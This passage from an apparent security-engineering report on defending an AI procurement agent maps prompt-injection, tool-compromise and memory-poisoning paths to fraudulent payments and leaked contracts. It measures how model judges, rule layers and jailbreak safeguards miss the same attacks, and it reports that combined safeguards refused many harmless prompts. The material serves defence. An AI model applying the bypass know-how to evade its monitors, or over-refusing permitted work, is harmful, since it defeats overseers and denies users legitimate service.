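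The proof is sound, but its result depends mostly on the condition that the payload stays entirely in another layer. On path D the false bank details begin in memory, yet the attacker gets no money until the account number reaches the payment system. A rule there can reject it without reading the agent's notes. Payments pass through a narrow point where a few controls can cover many paths, but other harms have no such point. If poisoned notes led the agent to favour one supplier in its comparisons, no single action would look wrong, and protection at each stage would make more sense.

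The working rule does not distinguish weak controls from strong ones, or estimate how often two controls would miss the same attack. It covers only the paths on the map and the dependencies that somebody has noticed. It also does not help against harm done with proper authority, such as when a genuine supplier charges too much.

### A second set for the procurement agent

The team's first set fails the rule on every path. A better set uses seven controls, most of which leave the model's judgement out:

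- A payee rule refuses any payment to an account that isn't in the company's supplier list.
- A separate reading agent, with no tools of its own, reads emails and delivery confirmations and passes on a summary in a fixed format.
- An outbound recipient list restricts the agent's emails to approved addresses.
- An employee approves the first payment to any new account.
- Pinned components keep the scheduling tool's description, and any code installed on the company's machines, at the version somebody reviewed.
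- Controlled memory writes keep bank details out of the agent's notes and record where each note came from.
- A payment delay holds every payment for one working day (an illustrative period) while the system notifies the supplier's contact of the account it is about to pay.

The team should run the payee rule outside the agent's own software, where a compromised scheduling tool with stolen credentials could otherwise bypass it. The payment system should accept proposals only through the policy engine, whoever sends them. It should also enforce the approval and the delay.

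Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, looked for such bypasses in agents that make payments. For every ordered pair of layers, they asked whether a compromise in the first could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second layer's own defences. This produced twelve kinds of attack, three of which they describe as more speculative because few published cases support them. The procurement team can ask the same question about each component that can reach the payment system.

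| Path | Preventing | Limiting | Detecting | Recovering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: email to payment | Payee rule, approval of new payees | Separate reading agent | Notice to supplier | Cancellation during the delay |
| B: email to leaked contracts | Outbound recipient list | Separate reading agent | None | None |
| C: compromised tool misleads the agent | Payee rule, approval of new payees, pinned components | Separate reading agent | Notice to supplier | Cancellation during the delay |
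| C: compromised tool calls the payment system itself | Payee rule, approval of new payees, pinned components | None | Notice to supplier | Cancellation during the delay |
| D: email to note to later payment | Controlled memory writes, payee rule, approval of new payees | Separate reading agent | Notice to supplier | Cancellation during the delay |

The three payment paths now appear to satisfy the rule comfortably. The payee rule and the approval would each stop a payment to an unknown account, and neither depends on how the agent's model behaves. The notice and the power to cancel count as one further control, because neither would stop a payment without the other. Pinning contributes less than it appears to in the table, because it doesn't cover the results that the scheduling tool returns.

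Path B is still weakly protected. The recipient list blocks an attacker who writes from an unfamiliar address, and the reading agent removes most hidden commands. But an attacker who has taken over a genuine supplier's mailbox is already on the list, so the only remaining control is the reading agent, whose protection depends on a model. The list also doesn't stop the EchoLeak image trick.

Two additions would fix this. First, the contract archive could issue a credential for one supplier's contracts at a time, with ordinary software choosing the supplier from the buyer's request before the model starts. An intruder in supplier X's mailbox could then obtain X's prices, which were probably in the mailbox anyway, but not those of X's competitors. Second, the team could add the filter on images in the agent's answers. Each variant of path B would then have the reading agent and one control that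 still works if the model is compromised, which is the minimum the rule allows. The team should consider going beyond that minimum on this path in particular, since nobody can recall a leaked contract.

### One list behind two controls

A more serious problem is missing from the second table. Suppose the company lets the agent update suppliers' addresses and contact names. The supplier list keeps these details in the same record as the bank account, and the agent's permission covers the whole record, so the agent can also change the bank details.

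An attacker posing as a known supplier writes that the firm has moved offices and changed banks. The reading agent summarises the message accurately. The acting agent updates the firm's entry in the supplier list, and two weeks later it proposes a payment to the new account. The payee rule compares the account with the supplier list and finds a match. Because this is the first payment to that account, the system asks an employee to approve it. The approval screen shows the proposed account beside the matching one in the supplier list. A very attentive employee might notice that the entry changed recently, but the screen otherwise looks reassuring.

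The company believed it had two independent checks, but both relied on the same list. The supplier notice doesn't help either, because it goes to a new contact address that was also in the attacker's email.

A little algebra makes the dependency visible. Let R mean that the payee rule's code is faulty, P that the approver is careless, N that nobody acts on the notice, and L that the supplier list is wrong. Each control fails if its own fault occurs or if the list is wrong, and the path opens only if all three fail:

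(R or L) and (P or L) and (N or L) = L or (R and P and N)

So there are two cut sets. One contains the three separate faults, as the team expected from the table, and the other contains only the supplier list.

The obvious repair is to take away the agent's permission to edit bank details and contacts. This blocks the attack just described, but the checks still share a dependency. A mistaken edit by an employee, or an intruder with a finance login, would defeat all three in the same way. The team should therefore also give the approver another source. The employee could phone the number in the signed contract, which the agent can read but not change, and the notice could go to the contact named there. If K means that the contact details in the contract are wrong, the path now opens when

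(R or L) and (P or K) and (N or K)

is true. Multiplying this out gives four cut sets: {R, K}, {L, K}, {R, P, N} and {L, P, N}. The approval and the notice still share the contract, but the payee rule doesn't depend on it. At least two things now have to go wrong, so path A satisfies the working rule.

### Other things that controls share

The supplier list was hard to spot because it is business data, and a diagram of security controls would probably leave it out. A more reliable method is to write under each control everything it needs in order to work, then look for the same entry under two controls in one row. Six kinds of dependency deserve a check every time:

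| Dependency | How it could disable two controls | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent and its judge run on one model, and the same text fools both | Pair the judge with a fixed rule |
| Credential | One password stored on the agent's server can change both the payee rule and the approval settings | Give each control its own credential, and give the agent neither |
| Host | The policy engine and the monitor run on the agent's server, and a sandbox flaw exposes both | Run them elsewhere, and refuse payments when the engine doesn't answer |
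| Settings | One file turns on both the approval step and the payment delay | Keep separate files, with a second person reviewing changes |
| Log | The monitor and the employee who reviews payments both read a log that the agent writes | Use the payment system's own log for at least one of them |
| Administrator | One employee can edit the supplier list and approve payments | Divide the two jobs between people |

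*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) warns that external monitors share weaknesses with the agent if they use the same family of models. A monitor that uses another company's model should help, but *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that researchers have also measured correlated errors across models from different vendors. A rule that compares account numbers is a more independent check than a second model.

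A shared component is dangerous only if its failure leaves the attack path open. The payee rule and the payment system may use the same electricity supply, but a power cut stops the payments too. The table therefore covers what happens when the policy engine doesn't respond. If the payment system allows payments when it gets no response, an attacker only has to crash the engine to get a payment through.

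### Where published defences cluster

A team that chooses controls from the research literature will probably end up with something close to the first set. The 2026 revision of Shahriar and colleagues' survey covers 274 papers, 92 of which propose or evaluate a defence. Only 6 of those 92 address attacks that begin before the agent runs, such as poisoned plugins and compromised suppliers. When the researchers assigned each paper a single main attack, these attacks accounted for 3 of 81 papers, compared with 30 for injection. The most common technique, used in 49 of the 92 papers, was to have a model monitor the agent.

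The same survey also classifies defences by when they act, which is separate from when the attack starts. In 72 of the 92 papers, the main defence acts before the model begins to reason, for example by filtering its input. An email filter belongs to this group but does nothing about a compromised scheduling tool. These counts measure researchers' attention, not how well the defences work, but they show where a team would have to look harder.

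Chu's April 2026 survey uses a grid that crosses the seven layers with four kinds of attack, grouped by timing: those that act at once, those that last for one session, those that carry over into later sessions, and those that lie dormant or build up gradually. Chu placed 15 classes of defence in the resulting 28 cells, which left 7 empty. Three of the empty cells concern the underlying model and two concern third-party components. The tool and agent-coordination layers have one each, both for dormant or gradual attacks.

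The count of seven empty cells is uncertain. Chu coded the papers alone, and each class of defence comes from a single paper. The survey's search also excluded vendors' reports and security-conference talks, so an empty cell doesn't prove that no defence exists. The three cells for the underlying model are empty partly because Chu strictly credits safety training only with stopping attacks that act at once. Chu reports documented attacks in three of the seven empty cells, but the survey's table of papers has entries in six of them. A filled cell means only that somebody claims to cover it. None of the ten benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that carry over from one session to another.

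Still, one of the grid's empty cells suggests a path missing from the procurement map, in which an attack enters through a third-party component and takes effect in a later session. The compromised scheduling tool could put false bank details in a delivery confirmation, and the agent could save them in its notes, where another buyer could trigger the attack weeks later. This would combine paths C and D. The payee rule and the approval would still stop the payment, even though no published defence in the survey is claimed to cover this cell. The controlled memory writes would help only if they treated the tool's results as outside content, which a team thinking mainly about email might forget.

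*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in case studies of OpenClaw, that defences which protect one interface at a time are weak against attacks that unfold over several stages, such as those that pass through plugins and memory.

### Choosing from a catalogue

Many organisations choose their controls from a standard catalogue instead of starting with attack paths. The best-known catalogue is SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A companion volume, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, provides three sets of security controls, for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, and a set of privacy controls that applies at every impact level.

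An organisation picks the baseline for its impact level and then tailors it. Open Security Architecture's *PL-11 Baseline Tailoring* reproduces the steps. For the procurement agent, the team would first identify controls the company already provides centrally, such as the login system. It would set aside controls that don't apply and choose substitutes for any it cannot use. It would then fill in values the catalogue leaves open, such as how often somebody reviews access, and add any necessary controls the baseline lacks. Finally, it would record how to implement each control.

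An overlay is a set of controls tailored in advance for a particular technology or setting. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a notice from August 2025, defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance. The concept paper proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents.

The agent overlays don't exist yet. NIST hoped to publish a first draft for one of the uses early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released only an outline, for AI that makes predictions, such as software that screens job applicants. In that outline, NIST (2026) puts the agent volume last of five and expects to finish the series in 2027, if resources allow. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the executive order on terminology. The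 updated project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists both agent overlays as "proposed use cases" and has no draft of either.

A team can borrow from the January outline in the meantime. Its candidate controls include least privilege, preventing data from leaving, restricting who may make changes, and checking that components are authentic. These correspond to the procurement agent's limited credentials, recipient list, protected settings and pinned tools. The outline is written for organisations that already have the moderate baseline in place, so a team that adopts only the extra controls would lack the baseline ones.

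A catalogue helps a team remember whole categories of controls, such as logging or staff access, that it may overlook when focused on attack paths. But it sorts controls by kind, and an organisation can complete every item without asking which path each one blocks. The procurement agent could have passed such a review while still able to edit the supplier list. It had a recipient list, pinned components, human approval and a rule for payments, yet one false record would have defeated every check on path A. The team would have caught the problem through the item on restricting changes only if it saw the supplier list as part of the security system and not just as business data.

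The remedy is to add two columns to the checklist, one for the paths each control blocks and one for what it depends on. The January outline lists threat modelling as a sample control, so a reviewer has good grounds to ask for both columns.

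## Estimating how often controls fail together

Two controls that seem to have nothing in common may still miss the same attacks. Designers usually estimate the share of attacks that would get past both by multiplying the two controls' miss rates.

### The multiplication argument

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, gives a typical calculation for a government chatbot. An attacker who escalates gradually over a conversation has to get past four layers, the last of which is a human reviewer. Patil estimates the chances of getting past them as 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%. Multiplying these gives

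0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00045

or about one attack in 2,200.

The product is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure to stop an attack doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. Patil states this condition and expects three of the layers to break it, because they all analyse the meaning of the text. Without independence, the four estimates imply only that at most 5% of attacks succeed, since an attack that gets past every layer must get past the strongest one. This upper limit is more than a hundred times the product.

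In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) do similar arithmetic for an insurance company's assistant, then list three ways the arithmetic can fail. Text that fools a model may also fool a judge from the same model family. The input and output filters will both miss attacks written in transliterated Telugu if neither can parse it. And when one model reads untrusted text and another acts, an attack that passes through the channel between them can defeat the arrangement. Their illustrative figures also show that a layer helps only against attacks that reach it. A classifier on the user's message lowers the success rate of indirect injections only from 80% to 76%, because the injected text arrives in a retrieved document.

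### Two controls and their correlation

For two controls, an exact formula shows how much the overlap matters:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each control misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 when the controls fail independently, positive when they tend to miss the same attacks, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses.

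Suppose each control misses 10% of attacks. If ρ is 0, only the first term remains and 1% of attacks get past both. If ρ is 0.43, the joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.43 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.0387 ≈ 4.9%

If ρ is 1, the joint failure rate is 10% and the second control adds nothing. The middle case, ρ = 0.43, is realistic because it matches the median correlation between pairs of model judges in Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*.

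Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success in both cases. If the controls fail independently, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With the correlation of 0.43, it is about 99%. Over ten attempts, the chances are about 10% and 39%, so correlation makes a bigger relative difference when the company cuts attackers off early.

The correlation between two controls' failures can look modest even when the weaker control misses every attack that the stronger one misses. If one control misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 50%, ρ is only 0.33 in that case, and it cannot be higher. A team should therefore compare a measured correlation with the highest value that the two miss rates allow.

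### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before AI agents existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method's expected reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random test cases and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

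Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests, a figure implied by the researchers' test statistic. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so copying between classmates is an unlikely explanation. One such fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at the chosen point is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the students named similar parts as the most difficult.

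Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused them of misdescribing it. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop the software would probably do little to reduce these shared failures. A second version can still be useful, but its benefit has to be measured, because multiplying the individual failure rates would have greatly underestimated how often versions failed together.

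### Hard cases defeat unrelated controls

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this line of research to attacks. They consider two intrusion detectors, A and B. For any particular attack, each has some chance of missing it, and the two may fail independently on that attack. Averaged over all attacks, however, the joint miss rate is

(A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance

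The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 80% of the hostile emails sent to the procurement agent are crude, and two controls always catch them. The other 20% are subtle, and each control independently misses half of these. Each control then misses 10% of all attacks, so multiplying their miss rates predicts that both will miss 1%. The actual rate is 20% × 50% × 50%, or 5%, which is five times the prediction. This could happen even if the controls ran on different models, servers and credentials, so a table of their shared dependencies would not reveal the problem.

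An attacker can also choose which kind of email to send. One who sends only subtle emails faces a joint miss rate of 25%, and has about a 94% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack.

They also explain why the two best controls may not make the best pair. Suppose the company replaces the second control with one that catches every subtle email but misses one crude email in eight. The new control still misses 10% of attacks overall, but no attack gets past both controls. The procurement agent's payee rule complements an email classifier similarly, by stopping the plain lies about bank accounts that the classifier tends to miss.

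### Rules and judges on 1,119 actions

Yang's October 2026 study measured this overlap for controls that check an agent's proposed actions. It used 1,119 labelled actions, such as shell commands and changes to cloud settings, of which 560 were dangerous enough that a control should block them. The study tested a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four model judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models of different sizes (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each control could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review.

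The table counts a request for human review as a catch.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku judge and Opus judge | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The rules were less accurate than the Haiku judge but complemented the Opus judge much better. Switching vendors didn't have the same effect, since a DeepSeek judge overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude judges did with one another.

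Yang also expresses each result as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate, if each missed attacks at the average rate of the controls being tested. The average is a geometric mean, which for two controls is √(p₁p₂). The formula is

number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(average miss rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the Haiku and Opus judges, this gives

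ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.1054) = −2.96 ÷ −2.25 ≈ 1.32

The two judges therefore provide the protection of about one and a third independent layers. For the rules and the Opus judge, the average miss rate is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, and the result is

ln(0.0125) ÷ ln(0.119) = −4.38 ÷ −2.13 ≈ 2.06

When Yang counted requests for review as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65.

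This measure is misleading without its floor, the lowest value it could take if the controls overlapped completely. The floor is 1 for two controls with the same miss rate and higher when their miss rates differ. Yang also tested a crude blocklist that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. Pairing it with a judge would give at least 1.83 layers even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed. The floor for the rules and the Opus judge is 1.06, so their score of 2.06 indicates that the rules helped.

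### A better rule pack that added nothing

Vendors usually advertise how well a security product works alone. In Yang's tests, a control's performance alone was a poor guide to how much it added when combined with other controls.

A pack of extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when Yang combined the rules with any three of the judges, the pack stopped no additional attacks, because the judges already caught everything it added. The original rules were much more useful. The three Claude judges together missed 32 of the 560 dangerous actions, counting requests for review as misses. Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge stopped 13 of these, while adding the original rules instead stopped 28.

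Independence also helps little if a control misses too much. Yang's cases came from three collections. The developers had used one to tune the rules and another to find and repair gaps in them, and the rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of those two. In the third, which covered unfamiliar areas such as cloud identity and databases, the rules missed 52.9%. Such a control lets through roughly half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently. The procurement team should expect a similar drop in detection if it writes rules for invoices and then gives the agent a tool for supplier contracts.

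The advantage of mixing rules and judges also shrank on another research team's collection of dangerous shell scripts, where each control missed most of the scripts. The rules' and judges' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, and most of the overlap came from scripts that were hard for every control. Misses still overlapped more between pairs of judges.

### Escalations and changing model versions

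One judge asked for human review far more often than the others, on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Counting those requests as catches gave it a miss rate of 1.4%, the lowest of any control. Counting them as misses raised the rate to 9.8%. Changing how requests were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting them as catches always favoured the judge that asked most often.

Whether an escalation should count as a catch or a miss depends on the company's reviewer. It is close to a catch if the procurement agent's reviewer checks each payment properly, and close to a miss if the reviewer is overloaded and approves everything. A company should measure the reviewer's decisions and use the result to score escalations, because if every escalation counted as a catch, a judge that escalated everything would appear perfect.

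Yang's other practical problem was that the judge being tested sometimes changed without warning. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the field that records which model answered each call. The switch affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar collection and 32% of those in the collection used for tuning. Anyone who compared the collections without checking this field could have mistaken a difference between models for a difference between attacks.

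A judge's errors can depend heavily on the model version. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms on 379 harmless ones. In a later run that fixed the version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. An earlier run recorded as using Sonnet 4.6 raised only 6, so differences in how Yang collected the answers also affected the false alarms. The overlap between controls was more stable. When Yang repeated the tests with fixed versions, pairs of judges were still worth fewer than 1.4 layers, and the rules with a judge were worth about two.

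### Why independence was not established

Yang explicitly does not conclude that rules and judges fail independently. Both missed the same seven of 560 cases, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. That range includes 1.4%, the product of the individual miss rates and so the rate expected under independence, but it also includes rates nearly twice as high.

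Yang also ran a formal test based on the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed with the odds that it misses one they caught. A ratio of 1 means independence. The test required the plausible range for the ratio to lie entirely between 0.5 and 2, and no pair passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the range was 0.31 to 10.02, so the data could not rule out strong overlap. All four pairs of rules and judges passed a looser test, but so did two judges that clearly failed together, so passing it does not show that two controls fail independently.

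The study has other limits. Yang developed the software that contains the rules, and most of the test cases came from the same project. More importantly, no attacker adapted to the controls. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write a dangerous action that matches none of them, then concentrate on fooling the judge. For the procurement agent, Yang's results are a good reason to pair a rule with a judge rather than use two judges, but they don't justify multiplying the rule's and the judge's miss rates.

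### Seven safeguards and an adaptive attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did test an adaptive attacker. Their August study concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model from 2023:

- a filter for improbable text
- a filter for unusual tokens
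- a separate guard model that classified prompts and answers
- two classifiers that read the chat model's internal activations at different depths
- a system prompt that encouraged refusals
- a method that scrambled several copies of the prompt slightly and used the majority result

For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search rewrote the prompt to get past the defence it faced.

The study separates three quantities that people often confuse. The first is whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker can write a different prompt for each safeguard. The second is whether both safeguards miss the same prompt, which the formula for two controls describes. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against the complete system. For the procurement agent, the first would be whether an attacker seeking a competitor's prices could get one message past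 the email classifier and a different message past the model judge. Even if the attacker could do this, there might be no single message that gets past both, or the attacker might not be able to find one.

On the first quantity, the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack several times on the model without any safeguards. Different runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.03, well within the measurement error. Accounting for some requests being easier to get answered removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards, so the original correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

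Without that comparison, the safeguards would have appeared to cause a pattern that was already there. Case difficulty explained less of the overlap on Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily, where accounting for it removed 34%. Yang's similar correction for the judges removed between 32% and 62%, depending on how the calculation defined difficulty and counted requests for review. Neither study therefore establishes precisely how much overlap comes from hard cases and how much from similarities between the controls.

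Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The results from the improbable-text filter and one of the classifiers had a correlation of 1 because neither safeguard blocked a single prompt. Both therefore performed the same as having no safeguard. The researchers recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison to reveal these cases.

### The assembled system did worse than its parts suggested

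The researchers first predicted how well the complete system would work by counting the harmful requests that had succeeded against every safeguard when each was tested alone. This was already more careful than multiplying the individual failure rates, because it used the actual overlap between the results. They then attacked the assembled system.

By this estimate, the six safeguards other than the guard model should together have let through 47% of attacks, but they let through 57%. The strongest of the six let through 65% on its own, so combining them lowered the attack success rate by 8 percentage points instead of the predicted 18. None of the four pairs tested let through fewer attacks than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

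The guard model appeared to be the exception, since only 3% of attacks got past it. But when the researchers used a language model to rewrite the attacks, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, 19% got past. Every other safeguard let through fewer attacks in this second test. An estimate of joint failure based on the guard model's 3% would have been far too low against the new attacker.

Combining the safeguards also increased refusals of harmless prompts. In separate tests, at least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that every safeguard had allowed when tested alone. If the safeguards had refused prompts independently, the expected figure would have been 81. The researchers attribute the extra refusals to interactions. Two of the safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, so other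 parts of the system received different input than in the separate tests.

### From chat models to agents

These percentages should not be applied to the procurement agent. Vicuna and Llama-2 are old and small, and every attack was a single message. Jailbreaks are also meant to elicit harmful answers, while the agent's main danger is a harmful action. Most of the safeguards did almost nothing against the main attack, whereas a rule that compares bank accounts should be more effective. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their results may not hold for prompt injection or the most capable models.

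The three quantities do carry over, because an agent's controls can also behave differently together than they do separately. Yang tested controls that each read the same proposed action without changing it, but the procurement agent's separate reading agent changes what later controls receive. Its summary might remove strange phrasing from an email, so the reading agent and a model judge together could miss an attack that the judge alone would have caught. The summary might also leave out a purchase-order number and cause an employee to reject a genuine invoice. Testing the reading agent and the judge separately would reveal neither problem.

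The payee rule interacts with other controls much less because it reads the account number directly from the proposed payment. For this reason, simple controls at the end of a path are easier to combine, and they are also easier to test. But tests with a correct supplier list cannot measure what happens when someone has changed the list.

### What to record

Ordinary security logs are usually no help in estimating joint failure, because they stop at the first control that blocks an attack. If the email classifier catches a message, nobody learns whether the model judge would have caught it too. In a test environment, the team should let every control record a verdict on the same attack, even after another has blocked it. For each case, the record should contain:

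- the type of attack and the exact input that each control received
- each control's verdict, with escalations separate from blocks
- what the human reviewer decided about each escalation
- the model version that actually answered, and the version of every rule and setting
- what happened when the team ran the same attack with no controls
- whether the attacker knew the defences and could adapt to them

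The team can then count joint misses directly. The correlation is useful for comparing possible pairs, but a direct count estimates the joint miss rate better and doesn't require assuming independence. With three or more controls, a direct count is essential because the correlations between pairs aren't enough to calculate how often all the controls fail together.

The test set should include harmless requests, because false blocks add up when any one control can stop an action. The team should also test the system end to end, since testing each control separately misses interactions between controls. If two controls change each other's input, the team should use the end-to-end result.

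Attacks that fail without any controls don't belong in the calculation. If the agent ignores half of the test emails even when unprotected, counting those as successes for the controls would make every control look more effective and could make the controls appear to agree more than they do.

### When only a bound is possible

The team often has a separate miss rate for each control, perhaps from two vendors that used different tests. It can then conclude only that the joint miss rate is no higher than the lower of the two. If one control misses 10% of attacks and the other 20%, the joint rate could be anything from 0 to 10%. The limit assumes that both rates apply to the attacks the company faces and that combining the controls doesn't weaken either.

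Miss rates for separate types of attack allow a tighter bound. Littlewood and Strigini take the lower miss rate for each type, multiply it by that type's share of attacks, and add the results. The procurement agent's defences on path B provide an example, with illustrative figures:

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | Missed by recipient list | Missed by reading agent | Lower rate × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
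| From an unfamiliar address | 80% | 1% | 10% | 0.8% |
| From a supplier's hijacked mailbox | 20% | 100% | 10% | 2.0% |

The joint miss rate is at most 2.8%. Without separating the types, the team would know only that the recipient list misses 20.8% overall and the reading agent misses 10%, so the bound would be 10%. The bound is still 10% for an attacker who has hijacked a mailbox (the second row), because the reading agent is the only control that works there. The company should report this 10% bound beside the average.

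A test with no joint misses also gives only an upper bound on the joint miss rate. As a rule of thumb, if no failures occur in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. In the collection that Yang's developers used for tuning, the rules and each judge had no joint misses in 129 dangerous cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%.

The number of tests needed quickly becomes impractical. If two independent controls each miss one attack in a thousand, both would miss one attack in a million. Confirming that rate would take about three million tests without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low.

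Human controls reach this limit much sooner. The procurement company might stage 50 fraudulent bank account changes to test whether employees call the supplier, but it couldn't stage thousands without disrupting their work and teaching them to expect a test. If the employees catch all 50, their true miss rate could still be about 6%. Multiplying that by a small miss rate for the payee rule would give a very low combined miss rate, but no test would support it.

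These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. An adaptive attacker may find a new kind of attack that gets past both controls, so the company should not present a figure from fixed attacks as the most that such an attacker could achieve.

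## Weighing another control against its cost

Even a rough bound on joint failures can help a company decide whether to add another control. The procurement team could always add one more, but each control costs something to run, so the team has to decide where to put the next one and when to stop.

### What one more control is worth

A control's value is the expected loss it prevents on the paths it guards, given the controls already there, minus its cost in money, delay, false blocks and human attention. For each path,

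loss prevented = attempts per year × fall in success rate × loss per success

The value of a new control depends on the controls already in place, because even a good product may only stop attacks that those controls already stop. The extra rule pack, for example, stopped nothing new alongside three model judges. The value of a control that guards several paths, such as the payee rule, includes its benefit on each one.

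In this illustrative example, attackers make 90 attempts a year on path A (hostile email to payment) and 10 on path C (compromised tool to payment). At present, 5% of attempts on A and 40% on C succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The team is considering a control that costs $30,000 a year and would stop 90% of the attacks that now succeed on one path. It would also wrongly block 2% of the company's 50,000 annual payments. An employee would need 20 minutes to resolve each of those 1,000 false blocks, which adds $20,000 a year at $60 an hour.

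- On path A, the control prevents 90 × (0.05 − 0.005) × $50,000 = $202,500.
- On path C, it prevents 10 × (0.40 − 0.04) × $50,000 = $180,000.

After subtracting the $50,000 cost, the control is worth $152,500 on A and $130,000 on C, so the team would put it on A.

### Attackers who choose their path

That answer assumes attackers keep to their usual paths. Suppose instead that all 100 attempts come from people who can use either path and know which is weaker. They would all use C, and the expected loss would be 100 × 40% × $50,000, or $2 million. More controls on A would not reduce this loss, because attackers would still succeed 40% of the time through C. One control on C would cut the success rate there to 4%, so attackers would move to A, where they succeed 5% of the time. The expected loss would fall to $250,000.

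A second control, on A, would lower the best attack's success rate only to 4%, because attackers would return to C. It would save 100 × 1% × $50,000 = $50,000 a year, which is what it costs, so the team could reasonably stop after the first control.

Whether attackers can switch depends on where they start. Anyone can email the agent, but path C requires a break-in at the scheduling company. A fraudster who sends the same fake invoice to thousands of firms won't attempt that, while a group that has singled out this company might. So the team should do the calculation separately for each kind of attacker in its threat model.

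Attackers can also switch targets after a failure. In the example, someone who tries C and then A would succeed 1 − 0.96 × 0.95 = 8.8% of the time even after the new control is added to C, if the attempts are independent. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models attackers who switch in this way. In one of its examples, an attacker can take a slow but certain route, or breach a first step that exposes 20 more controls, each with a 10% chance of failing. An attacker who treats these as 20 separate routes, each with its own first step, chooses the slow route and scores 0.082 on a scale that rewards speed. An attacker who realises that one breach exposes all 20 controls scores 0.177. A defender who planned for the first attacker would underestimate the second by about half. Hijacking a supplier's mailbox is a similar first step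 in an attack on the procurement agent, because it gives the attacker a way to reach payments, contracts and stored notes.

### Worst path or total expected loss

The team could try to minimise its total expected loss or the success rate of the attacker's best path. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out the standard model for the first aim:

net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

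Let z be the extra spending on security, v the chance that an attack succeeds without it, and S(z) the chance with it. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. The firm should spend until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

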